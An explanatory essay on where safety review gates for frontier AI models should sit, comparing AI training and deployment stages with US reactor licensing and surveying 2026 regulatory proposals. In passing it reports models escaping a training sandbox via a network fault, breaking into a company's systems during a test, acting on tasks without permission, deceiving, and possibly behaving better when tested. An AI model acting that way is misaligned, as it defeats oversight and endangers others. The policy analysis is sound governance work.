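# Safety review of frontier AI before training, before internal deployment and before public release

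## The stages of a frontier model and what a review gate does

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The company first trains the model, then tests it, lets its own staff use it and finally releases it to the public. A review gate is a point in this sequence that the model may not pass until someone has completed a safety review. Governments and companies disagree about where the gates should be and whether the reviewer should have the power to block a model.

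### From plan to public use

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient model to follow because the company described much of its training and testing in public posts.

At the planning stage, nobody can use the model because it doesn't exist yet. The company has a design, a stock of data and a computation budget. The plan can be quite exact. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), pretrained on text from the web using 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

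Pretraining comes next and usually takes longest. The model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. It takes no actions and needs no tools, so it has very little access to other systems. But engineers save checkpoints during training, and each checkpoint contains the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so theft becomes a risk from this step on. OpenAI's system card for Astra, a safety report published with the launch, lists encryption of checkpoints among the protections.

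The RL runs come next, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Many of these tasks involve writing and running code, so the model now acts on real computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts frontier RL runs and internal deployment among the company's highest-risk work, because both can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. The engineering around the model limits what it can reach, but that engineering can fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration fault in DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A month later, the company announced that frontier models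 would have no internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

Testing overlaps with training, because evaluators can run any checkpoint. The users during testing are researchers, sometimes including outsiders. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI described giving more than 100 outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) snapshots of an older model, GPT-4o, at various stages of training. Testing is also a form of use, because evaluators have to let a model try to break into computers to learn whether it can. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one test on known flaws in browser software, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In July 2026, during a hacking test, other OpenAI models broke into the real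 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Internal deployment begins when the company's staff use the model for practical work such as coding and research. For Astra, OpenAI put what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation before this step. The evaluation tests whether the model behaves as intended and can stop it from going further. Staff may then let a model use more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, IT之家 reports. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model built for long tasks, which failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored access in a limited form.

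The next stage is limited outside access. A small group of testers received Astra's advanced hacking abilities first, and a wider programme for people who defend computer systems was to follow. At public release, customers use the model through ChatGPT or a paid interface, and it gains access to whatever they connect it to. OpenAI can still monitor that use and cut it off. A developer that publishes the weights for download gives up this control.

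Development continues after a model is released, and the stages can repeat. OpenAI scrapped the release of a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found more deception than in GPT-6 Astra and a tendency to press on with tasks without permission. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company hopes to put the same base model through further RL runs. The stages can also overlap. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large RL run that it had held back for safety work, while it was still preparing Astra for release. A review gate "before training" could therefore come before pretraining, before each RL run, or both.

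### The safety case

The usual proposal is for reviewers at each of these gates to assess a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular operating context. They divide it into objectives (the claim), arguments (the reasoning for the claim), evidence (the support for that reasoning) and scope (the setting in which it all holds). Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. The developer must therefore explain why its tests are enough, so a list of the tests alone is not a safety case.

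A short invented example shows the parts. A company wants to continue an RL run in which a model learns to program.

- **Claim:** during this run the model will not reach any computer outside the training cluster.
- **Setting:** this cluster, without an internet connection, with a fixed list of tools, for thirty days.
- **Argument:** to get out, the model would have to break its sandbox (the sealed environment in which its code runs) and then cross the network boundary, and each is very unlikely.
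- **Evidence:** engineers told the latest checkpoint to escape, and it failed in all of 500 attempts.

A good reviewer would examine the steps from the evidence to the conclusion. The latest checkpoint is weaker than the model will be on day thirty. If the sandbox and the boundary each fail once in a hundred tries, both fail together once in ten thousand only if the failures are independent. One flaw in a service that both rely on would bring the odds back towards one in a hundred. And 500 failed attempts, even if they resemble what the model would really try, show only that the true success rate is probably below about 0.6 per cent. The illustrative objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is far stricter, a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Testing alone will not establish a figure that low, so the safety case has to rely heavily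 on argument.

When the company's engineers start using the same model, the evidence about the network boundary loses most of its value, because staff will connect the model to the internet on purpose. The company needs a different claim, perhaps that the model will not leak data or get round restrictions while it works among the company's code and messages, and that monitors would stop it if it tried. Selling the model to the public changes the claim again, because some customers will be hostile and the model has to withstand them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests in tests designed to trick it into giving hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is directly relevant to whether the product can be sold, but hardly relevant to whether a training run can be contained. One claim may also hold for a model while another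 fails. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved in the September escape from the training network, but its behaviour on users' tasks made it unfit to ship.

Most writing on AI safety cases is about deployment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, include internal deployment and add that their method could be adapted to decisions about continuing training. OpenAI has since applied the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for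 AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover RL training but not internal or public deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

A safety case also goes out of date. Clymer and colleagues propose that each case apply to a deployment window, after which the reviewer must reassess it, and that auditors withdraw approval sooner if new evidence undermines the argument. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer leaves a margin for later improvements to the model and must write a new case once that margin is used up, for instance after further training that takes more than a tenth of the pretraining computation. Without some such rule, a company could pass review with one model and then sell a different one under the same name.

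Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited simple design rules. Most practitioners think safety cases help, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, and critics have long warned that a polished argument can give false assurance. To counter this, Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a rival "risk case" and that the two sides debate in front of the reviewer.

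### Notification, report, review and approval

Public discussion often runs together four powers that differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest is notification, where the developer tells an authority that something will happen or has happened. For example, it might report that a training run above a certain size will begin in March, or that a model broke into somebody's server. The authority needs some other power to act on what it learns.

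Anyone can read a published report and object to it, but the developer can still go ahead with the model. California's Senate Bill 53, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risk. The framework must include the danger thresholds the developer uses, so the company largely writes the rules it has to follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such document, written for California's law and the European Union's AI Act.

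Outside review without a veto lets independent people examine the model or the evidence for themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work as embedded assessors. Depending on the assessment, they receive checkpoints, source code, training data and talks with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher's complaint that no assessor can see the company's Slack and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo's terms, reproduced in thezvi's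 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information from the published reports, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. None of the reported terms allows an assessor to stop a run, though a damning report might shame OpenAI into stopping one itself.

A reviewer with approval power can stop a model from moving to the next stage if they are not satisfied. An outside review without that power may use the same tests, documents and even reviewers, but the final decision is not theirs.

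A company can hold this power over itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. According to the Chinese financial press (卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*), the company's guidelines for RL runs also require a colleague outside the team to write a dissent report against the safety case, after which a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. The same report says OpenAI is still putting these rules into practice. Company gates of this sort have delayed or stopped work, as the delayed RL run and the scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra show.

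Company gates are common but uneven. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. But the people who hold a company's veto work for the company that a delay would hurt, and the company can rewrite its policy. A developer could not waive a regulator's gate, which would rest on a statute. The United States had no federal framework for AI in September 2026, when OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* lists requests for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. Most of these fall under notification and review, and the list does not mention a government power to refuse a model.

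### Four answers

The proposals for a regulator's gate come down to four positions. The second and third each add a gate to the one before.

1. **Review before public release only.** The developer trains and uses the model as it sees fit, and must show that it is safe before outsiders get it.
2. **Review before internal deployment as well.** The developer must also make its case before its own staff and systems put the model to work.
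3. **Review before training as well.** The developer must also show, before a large run starts, that it can carry out the run safely.
4. **No model-by-model approval.** The government oversees the developer as an organisation, including its security, its procedures and its record, and no single model waits for permission.

These positions differ on four questions. The first is which harms can occur before each gate, since a review at release is too late to prevent harm during training. The second is what anyone can know at each gate, since an early review leaves more time to prevent harm but less of a model to examine. The third is how to define in law where one stage ends and the next begins, when models go back into training while earlier versions are on sale. The fourth is whether a regulator could in practice refuse approval, given the staff, expertise and political backing needed to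 hold up a product on which a company has spent heavily.

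## How nuclear regulation splits the construction permit from the operating licence

Since 1954, American nuclear law has dealt with the limited evidence available at an early review by splitting the approval of a reactor into two decisions. A company first applies for a construction permit, based on a preliminary design. Years later, it applies for an operating licence, based on the final design and the finished plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can refuse either application.

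### What the regulator must find at each step

The rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Part 50 contains the two-step procedure, which 92 operating US reactors went through, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule*.

For a construction permit, the company submits a preliminary safety analysis report. This describes the site and the proposed design, sets out the criteria that the design has to meet, and gives a first analysis of how the main structures and systems would perform, including in accidents. It also contains early plans for staffing, quality control and emergencies. The report can be incomplete. Section 50.35, which FindLaw reproduces, lets the NRC issue a permit on an unfinished design if it finds four things:

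1. The company has described the proposed design, including the main engineering criteria and the major features that protect the public.
2. The company will supply the missing information in its final report, and that information "can reasonably be left for later consideration".
3. Where a safety feature still needs research, the company has said so and will carry out a research programme reasonably designed to settle the question.
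4. There is reasonable assurance that the research will settle these questions by the latest completion date in the application, and that the company can build and run the plant on that site without undue risk to the public.

A company may therefore start building before it has resolved every safety question, provided that it identifies each open question, has a way to answer it and does so by a set date. In the meantime, the NRC can require progress reports on the research.

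The permit authorises construction, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not approve any part of the design unless the company asks for a ruling on a particular feature. In March 2026 the agency permitted the reactor developer TerraPower to build a sodium-cooled plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. According to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*, the agency stressed in its order that the decision "does not constitute approval of the design".

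To get an operating licence, the company submits a final safety analysis report describing the finished design, the limits within which operators must run the plant and the results of the research. According to NRC guidance, the report must also include plans for testing before and during first operation. The NRC then makes the findings listed in *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code. The company must have substantially completed the plant as the permit requires, and there must be reasonable assurance that it can run the plant without endangering the public and that it will obey the regulations. The company must be technically qualified and, unless it is an electric utility, financially qualified. The licence must not harm national security or public health. If minor work remains, the NRC attaches limits that keep operation safe until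 the work is done.

Regulators require "reasonable assurance" at both steps. For the construction permit, they must judge a plant that has not yet been built and whether open questions will be answered. By the time they decide on the operating licence, the design is known and inspectors can walk through the plant.

### The 1961 case and the money already spent

One objection to two-step licensing is that no regulator will refuse an operating licence for a reactor that is already built and paid for. The US Supreme Court heard this argument in the first contested licensing case under the 1954 Act.

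In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities and manufacturers, applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. It was a fast breeder, which produces more fuel than it consumes, and few had been built. Time magazine put the price at $83 million. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a provisional permit that August, although its own committee of safety advisers had been noncommittal at best. Three trade unions objected to the permit.

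After long hearings, the Commission kept the permit in force. It acknowledged that nobody had established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. It found reasonable assurance only that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate safely at the site, and left the definitive safety finding to the operating licence stage. In 1960 a federal appeals court voted two to one to set the permit aside. In its opinion, published by Justia, the court called it "plainly probable, in a high degree" that a company with a permit would also get its operating licence.

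The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, held that the Commission could wait until the operating licence to make a definitive safety finding. The regulation referred to a general type of reactor because the Commission would be working from incomplete information. He wrote that reactors were also changing quickly and that engineers might solve problems "perhaps in the very process of construction itself".

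He answered the point about the money on legal grounds, since the government and the company conceded that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment when it ruled on the operating licence. The company was building at its own risk and might lose everything. Before it could operate, it would have to file a full hazards report, the safety advisers would have to report publicly, and the unions could object at a hearing and then go to court. Even with a licence, the company could raise the reactor to full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each. An early licensing paper in the NRC's files similarly described a conditional permit as giving the sponsor little more than legal authority to gamble on later approval.

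Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, dissented, reading the Act as requiring the safety finding before construction. He argued that once a company has spent millions, momentum favours the company over the public, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had voiced the same fear in 1954, when Congress was debating the Act. Industry witnesses worried instead that a company might spend heavily and then be unable to operate. Congress kept the construction permit and the operating licence as separate steps.

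Brennan's answer settles what the Commission was allowed to consider, but a rule against considering the money does not disprove Douglas's prediction about how officials would behave. The reactor, Fermi 1, received its operating licence in 1963, which fits that prediction, though the Commission may simply have judged the plant safe. In October 1966 a loose metal plate, which the builders had added late as a safety measure, blocked the flow of coolant. Some of the fuel melted, but the building contained the accident.

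### Shoreham, finished and never used

The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows that a company can finish a reactor and still never sell power from it. The Long Island Lighting Company proposed the plant in the mid-1960s, at an estimated cost of about $75 million, and received its construction permit in 1973. By the time construction ended in 1984, the cost had run into the billions. During construction, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require a workable plan for protecting people around a plant before it would license full-power operation. In February 1983 Suffolk County declared that nobody could safely evacuate the area. Governor Mario Cuomo's administration refused to approve an evacuation plan.

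The NRC allowed tests at up to 5 per cent of full power in 1985. In February 1989 the company agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar, and that April the NRC issued a full-power licence that nobody used. The plant had cost between $5 billion and $6 billion, and Long Island's electricity customers paid most of it. Workers finished dismantling the reactor in 1994.

Shoreham is weaker evidence against Douglas than it appears, because the agency that had allowed construction also licensed operation. Opposition from a county and a state stopped the plant, and neither had issued the construction permit or would have been embarrassed by an idle reactor. The case also undermines part of Brennan's answer, because the company was supposed to build at its own risk but its customers paid for much of the failure.

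The low-power tests were a further step between construction and operation. Section 50.57 lets a company apply for a licence to test at no more than 1 per cent of full power, and then for further operation short of full power. Testing at this level reveals faults while the reactor is producing little heat and few radioactive by-products. But the effects are expensive to undo. Shoreham's brief tests contaminated the reactor, so dismantling it meant handling radioactive material.

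Britain divides the process into more stages. An operator prepares a pre-construction safety report, a pre-commissioning report before it tests the plant with nuclear material, and a pre-operational report before routine operation. The regulator can pause the project at each stage while it checks the evidence.

### The combined licence and Vogtle 3

The NRC's *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989) added a second route, Part 52, in which one licence covers both construction and operation and most of the safety debate takes place before construction. The applicant must have a complete design, and eCFR's *§ 52.79 Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report* requires the application to contain the final safety analysis report. A reactor vendor can also have a standard design certified in advance, but only once the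 NRC has reached a final conclusion on every safety question about it.

Under a combined licence, the company may load fuel only once the NRC finds that the finished plant meets all the acceptance criteria agreed before construction. The licence lists these criteria with the inspections, tests and analyses used to check them. A typical entry might commit the company to a pump of a certain capacity, require it to run the pump, and state the flow that counts as a pass. Opponents can ask for another hearing at the fuel-loading stage, but the NRC's explanation of the 1989 rule acknowledges that the rule limits the issues they can raise more strictly than the agency first proposed. In essence, they have to show that the plant fails a criterion, and they can't reopen the question of whether the design was a good idea.

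Vogtle 3, in Georgia, was the first reactor to go through the whole process:

- **March 2008:** Southern Nuclear applies for combined licences for Vogtle 3 and its twin, Vogtle 4.
- **August 2009:** the NRC issues an early site permit, which settles most questions about the location.
- **February 2012:** the NRC grants the combined licences by four votes to one. The agency's chairman dissents because he wants a binding commitment to apply the lessons of the Fukushima accident.
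- **March 2013:** builders pour the first concrete for the reactor's foundations.
- **August 2022:** the NRC finds that Vogtle 3 meets its acceptance criteria, of which there are about 400.
- **October 2022:** operators load the fuel.
- **March 2023:** the reactor sustains its first chain reaction.
- **July 2023:** commercial operation begins.

More than ten years passed between the licence and permission to load fuel, and Southern needed more than a hundred licence amendments in that time as the design changed. The company and the regulator had agreed in advance on what a finished plant must do, so the last decision was mostly checking that it did. That arrangement suits a design that companies intend to build repeatedly. The 1989 rule protects such designs by forbidding changes to a certified design unless compliance or adequate protection of the public requires them. The NRC admitted that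 this would also delay some safety improvements.

### Reactor licensing in 2026

The companies behind the newest reactors have gone back to applying for a construction permit first. Kemmerer received its permit on 4 March 2026, and the NRC completed the technical review in under 18 months. At the end of September, after a 14-month review, the agency cleared the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, to build a small reactor at Clinch River. The authority already held a permit for the site (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). In November the NRC issued a permit for Long Mott, a plant of four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical works in Texas, which it counts as the year's third advanced-reactor construction permit (NRC, 2026).

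None of these plants is allowed to operate yet, and two may never be built. The Tennessee Valley Authority has announced no date for starting work. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), Dow has not decided whether to build and will use the time to finish the engineering, line up suppliers and prepare its application for an operating licence. One attraction of the two-step route for a first-of-a-kind design is that the company gets an early decision without having to settle every detail first.

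On 25 March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, a voluntary alternative to Parts 50 and 52 designed for all reactor technologies. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that Part 53 gives a central place to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each accident is and how bad it would be. The new rule keeps the construction permit separate from the operating licence. Its test for a construction permit, in Syfert's *10 C.F.R. § 53.1333*, largely repeats the old one and still lets the company leave questions until later when that is reasonable.

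On 1 July the NRC proposed to rewrite much of Parts 50, 52 and 53, with a final version due around the end of the year or early in 2027. The 553-page proposal extends to the legal definition of "construction", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A separate rule of 3 November sets deadlines for contested hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the most complex cases, including most permits and operating licences for commercial reactors, will usually follow an 18-month schedule.

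The definition of construction determines how much work a company may do before it has permission. NRC's *limited work authorizations for nuclear power plants* (2007) records that the industry's trade body asked the agency in 2006 to let companies begin site work unrelated to safety without prior authorisation. The NRC's final rule removed site clearing and excavation from the definition. TerraPower broke ground on the non-nuclear part of its Kemmerer plant before it received its permit, having argued that about two-thirds of the plant fell under Wyoming's jurisdiction rather than the NRC's. The start of this regulated stage has been in dispute for twenty years, even though the stage consists of physical construction.

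### Whether a model in training is like a reactor under construction

Splitting the decision works for reactors partly because engineers can calculate most of a reactor's behaviour from its design, so a regulator can assess the design before the plant exists. It also works because a plant without fuel can't release radiation, so a mistaken construction permit costs money but does not expose the public to a nuclear accident. The comparison with AI depends on how much of a model's behaviour developers can predict before training it, and on how far the public is safe from the model during training.

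Reviewers can use calculations to assess a reactor's design before it is built. Long Mott's fuel consists of coated particles, and the coating holds in fission products up to very high temperatures. Laboratories can heat such particles and measure what escapes without building the reactor. The developer therefore expects the plant to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, compared with ten miles for a conventional reactor. Calculation gave the reviewers a specific design to debate, but it did not prevent the accident caused by a loose plate at Fermi 1, which is a good reason to inspect the plant as built.

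AI developers can make forecasts too, but a reviewer can infer little about danger from them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites nuclear safety cases as a model for review before training. Belfield assumes that performance will keep rising reliably with computation and data, but also observes that developers often learn what a system can do only after training or even deploying it. A reviewer cannot tell from a forecast of somewhat better text prediction whether the next model will find unknown flaws in browser software, as GPT-6 Astra did in testing.

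Suppose a regulator applied section 50.35 to a training plan. The developer could describe the design (the number of parameters, the data and the computation) and promise to supply test results later. The research programme would be harder to specify. Engineers know what experiment would show whether a reactor coating survives a certain temperature, but there is no accepted experiment to show whether a model behaves the same way when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. A regulator would therefore struggle to find reasonable assurance that the developer will have the answer by the end of the run, and section 50.35 does not allow it to accept a promise to keep working on the question instead.

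The combined licence fits AI even less well, because it requires the regulator to know before construction what a good result looks like. Fixing acceptance criteria before training would have some value, since a developer could not then choose its pass marks after seeing the scores. But even a list of 400 agreed tests would miss failures that nobody had foreseen, as OpenAI's tests did with its long-task model. Inspectors would also learn much less from confirming that a training run followed its plan than they do from confirming that a plant matches its drawings, because they can predict a plant's behaviour from its drawings much better than a model's behaviour from its training plan.

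The equipment around the model is easier to judge in advance than the model itself. People design the training cluster, its network boundary and the encryption of its checkpoints, and a reviewer can examine all of these before training starts. The reviewers of Fermi 1 could not fully predict how the reactor would behave, but they relied on its steel-clad building, which could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, larger than any expert witness thought at all likely. A developer could likewise try to show that its containment would hold the most capable model the run might plausibly produce.

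However, nobody has an equivalent of the TNT figure for a model. An explosion also pushes on the whole building, whereas a capable model can look for a single weak point. The September escape from OpenAI's training network needed only one configuration fault.

The second fact, that the unfinished object is harmless, is more clearly untrue of AI. A half-built reactor has no chain reaction, but a half-trained model already works to some degree. The September escape happened in training, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened in a test. Brennan could accept a weaker finding at the permit stage because the regulator would decide again before anything dangerous ran. If training is partly operation, a regulator that approves all of it on construction-permit evidence has accepted some of the danger under the weaker standard.

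The question is then which stage of AI development corresponds to loading fuel. The closest matches are these:

| Reactor | Model | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Building the plant without fuel | Building the data centre and planning the run | Financial loss |
| Storing fresh fuel on site | Pretraining, once a checkpoint is worth stealing | Theft |
| Loading fuel and testing at low power | First RL runs and capability evaluations with tools | Accidents during restricted operation |
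| Raising power in steps | Internal deployment, then limited outside access | Larger accidents, with close supervision |
| Full commercial operation | Public release | Harm at full scale |

For an AI model, the equivalent of loading fuel into a reactor is giving a capable checkpoint tools for the first time, because that is when it can start to do what it was built to do. There is a case for placing this step earlier, at the start of pretraining, since that phase gives the model much of its ability. But a pretraining checkpoint unconnected to anything does no harm unless somebody takes it, so a security review would cover most of the danger at that stage. Fresh reactor fuel is similar, in that it is only weakly radioactive and a company needs a separate materials licence to keep it on site.

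On this reading, public release is a poor match for the operating licence, because the model has already been running for months, first in training and then in internal use. Applying the nuclear precedent literally would mean putting the stricter review before the first capable checkpoint starts using tools, and treating release like one of the later increases in a reactor's power.

The stepwise increases in reactor power carry over to AI better than the construction permit does. Under the Fermi 1 scheme, the regulator had to be satisfied at each step before the company could go further, and the evidence for each step came from running the same reactor at the level below. A developer can do something comparable by limiting a model's tools, the length of its tasks and the number of copies, then relaxing those limits in steps.

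Extrapolating from one step to the next is riskier for AI than for reactors, though. A reactor at 1 per cent of full power produces about 1 per cent of the heat, but one copy of a model with an internet connection may be able to do most of the damage that a hundred copies could. A model may also recognise that it is being restricted or tested and behave better than it will later.

The last difficulty is defining when a developer must seek approval. The NRC can write "before loading fuel" into a licence because an inspector can watch the fuel go in. In AI development, an engineer can give a checkpoint access to tools in an afternoon with no outward sign, and the same run may produce harmless checkpoints in its first week and dangerous ones in its fifth. A law on AI would have to use a measurable substitute, such as the computation spent so far, the results of a test or the first connection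 to a tool.

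## The case for reviewing models before public release

Public release is the easiest step in a model's development for a regulator to see, because a company can't sell a product to the public in secret. That is one reason most of the American proposals of 2025 and 2026 call for review before release. The heads of several AI companies support some version of this review, though they disagree about who should be able to block a release.

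### What a reviewer can do at release

The best argument for waiting until release is that the reviewer can then test the finished model together with the protections that determine how dangerous the product will be. These are the training that makes the model refuse some requests, the filters that catch others, and the monitoring of customers' accounts. A model that is very good at breaking into computers may still be fairly safe to sell if the filters work, but nobody can measure whether they work until they have been built.

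In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument about when to write laws. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have missed the worst ones. He says Anthropic learned from its own safety policy that if the requirements for future models are fixed in advance, 95 per cent of the compliance effort is likely to go into items that turn out to matter little. He now favours binding rules because the company's Claude Mythos Preview showed that the hacking danger is real. The same reasoning supports a late review over an early one, since a reviewer who sees the model doesn't have to guess which dangers to list.

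Public release also exposes most people to a model for the first time. Until then, its users are staff and invited testers, whom the company knows and can cut off. Days after Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. At that scale, hundreds of people will try a trick that only one user in a million would think of.

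Reviewing models at release also avoids interfering with research. Companies train many checkpoints that no customer ever uses, so reviewing only the models they want to sell keeps the number of reviews small. Safety researchers benefit too, because they need to work with dangerous models to study them.

Finally, governments have long done this kind of review. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to modern life but can kill many people if badly made. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

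One weakness of the comparison with drugs and aircraft is speed. Amodei himself says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he wants that process to go faster. A frontier model is out of date within months. The comparison also supports an earlier review in addition to the one before release, which is more than its supporters intend. An American drug company needs clearance before it first gives a new drug to human volunteers, and an aircraft maker needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype, so both regulators control restricted use as well as sale.

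### Who tests and who can block

Amodei's essay came with a more detailed plan, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The plan is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and then publish a review.

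Under this plan, a company would not need a certificate before releasing a model. A government agency could step in if the company failed to publish the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several checks on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court.

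In October 2026 Anthropic took a draft bill based on the framework to Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies and their models periodically, and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. To halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington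 halts dangerous AI*.

This puts the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of reactor licensing. Requiring the danger to be "imminent" makes the government's task harder still. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps of making a pathogen. Whether the danger is imminent depends partly on whether somebody is waiting to try, which evaluators cannot determine by testing the model.

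The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, sets a similar condition but gives the government more power. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

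Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a standards body review frontier AI models, according to the South African technology site TechCentral. The body would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test models for cyber and biological dangers and for deception. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

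The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was more sceptical. He told reporters that comparable international bodies in banking worked because non-compliance carried penalties, and that under a voluntary scheme "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". The White House has not favoured a compulsory scheme. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would be no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI.

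The government's scheme is voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency set secret benchmarks for hacking ability. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that these agencies also decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order explicitly states that it does not authorize a licensing or preclearance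 requirement.

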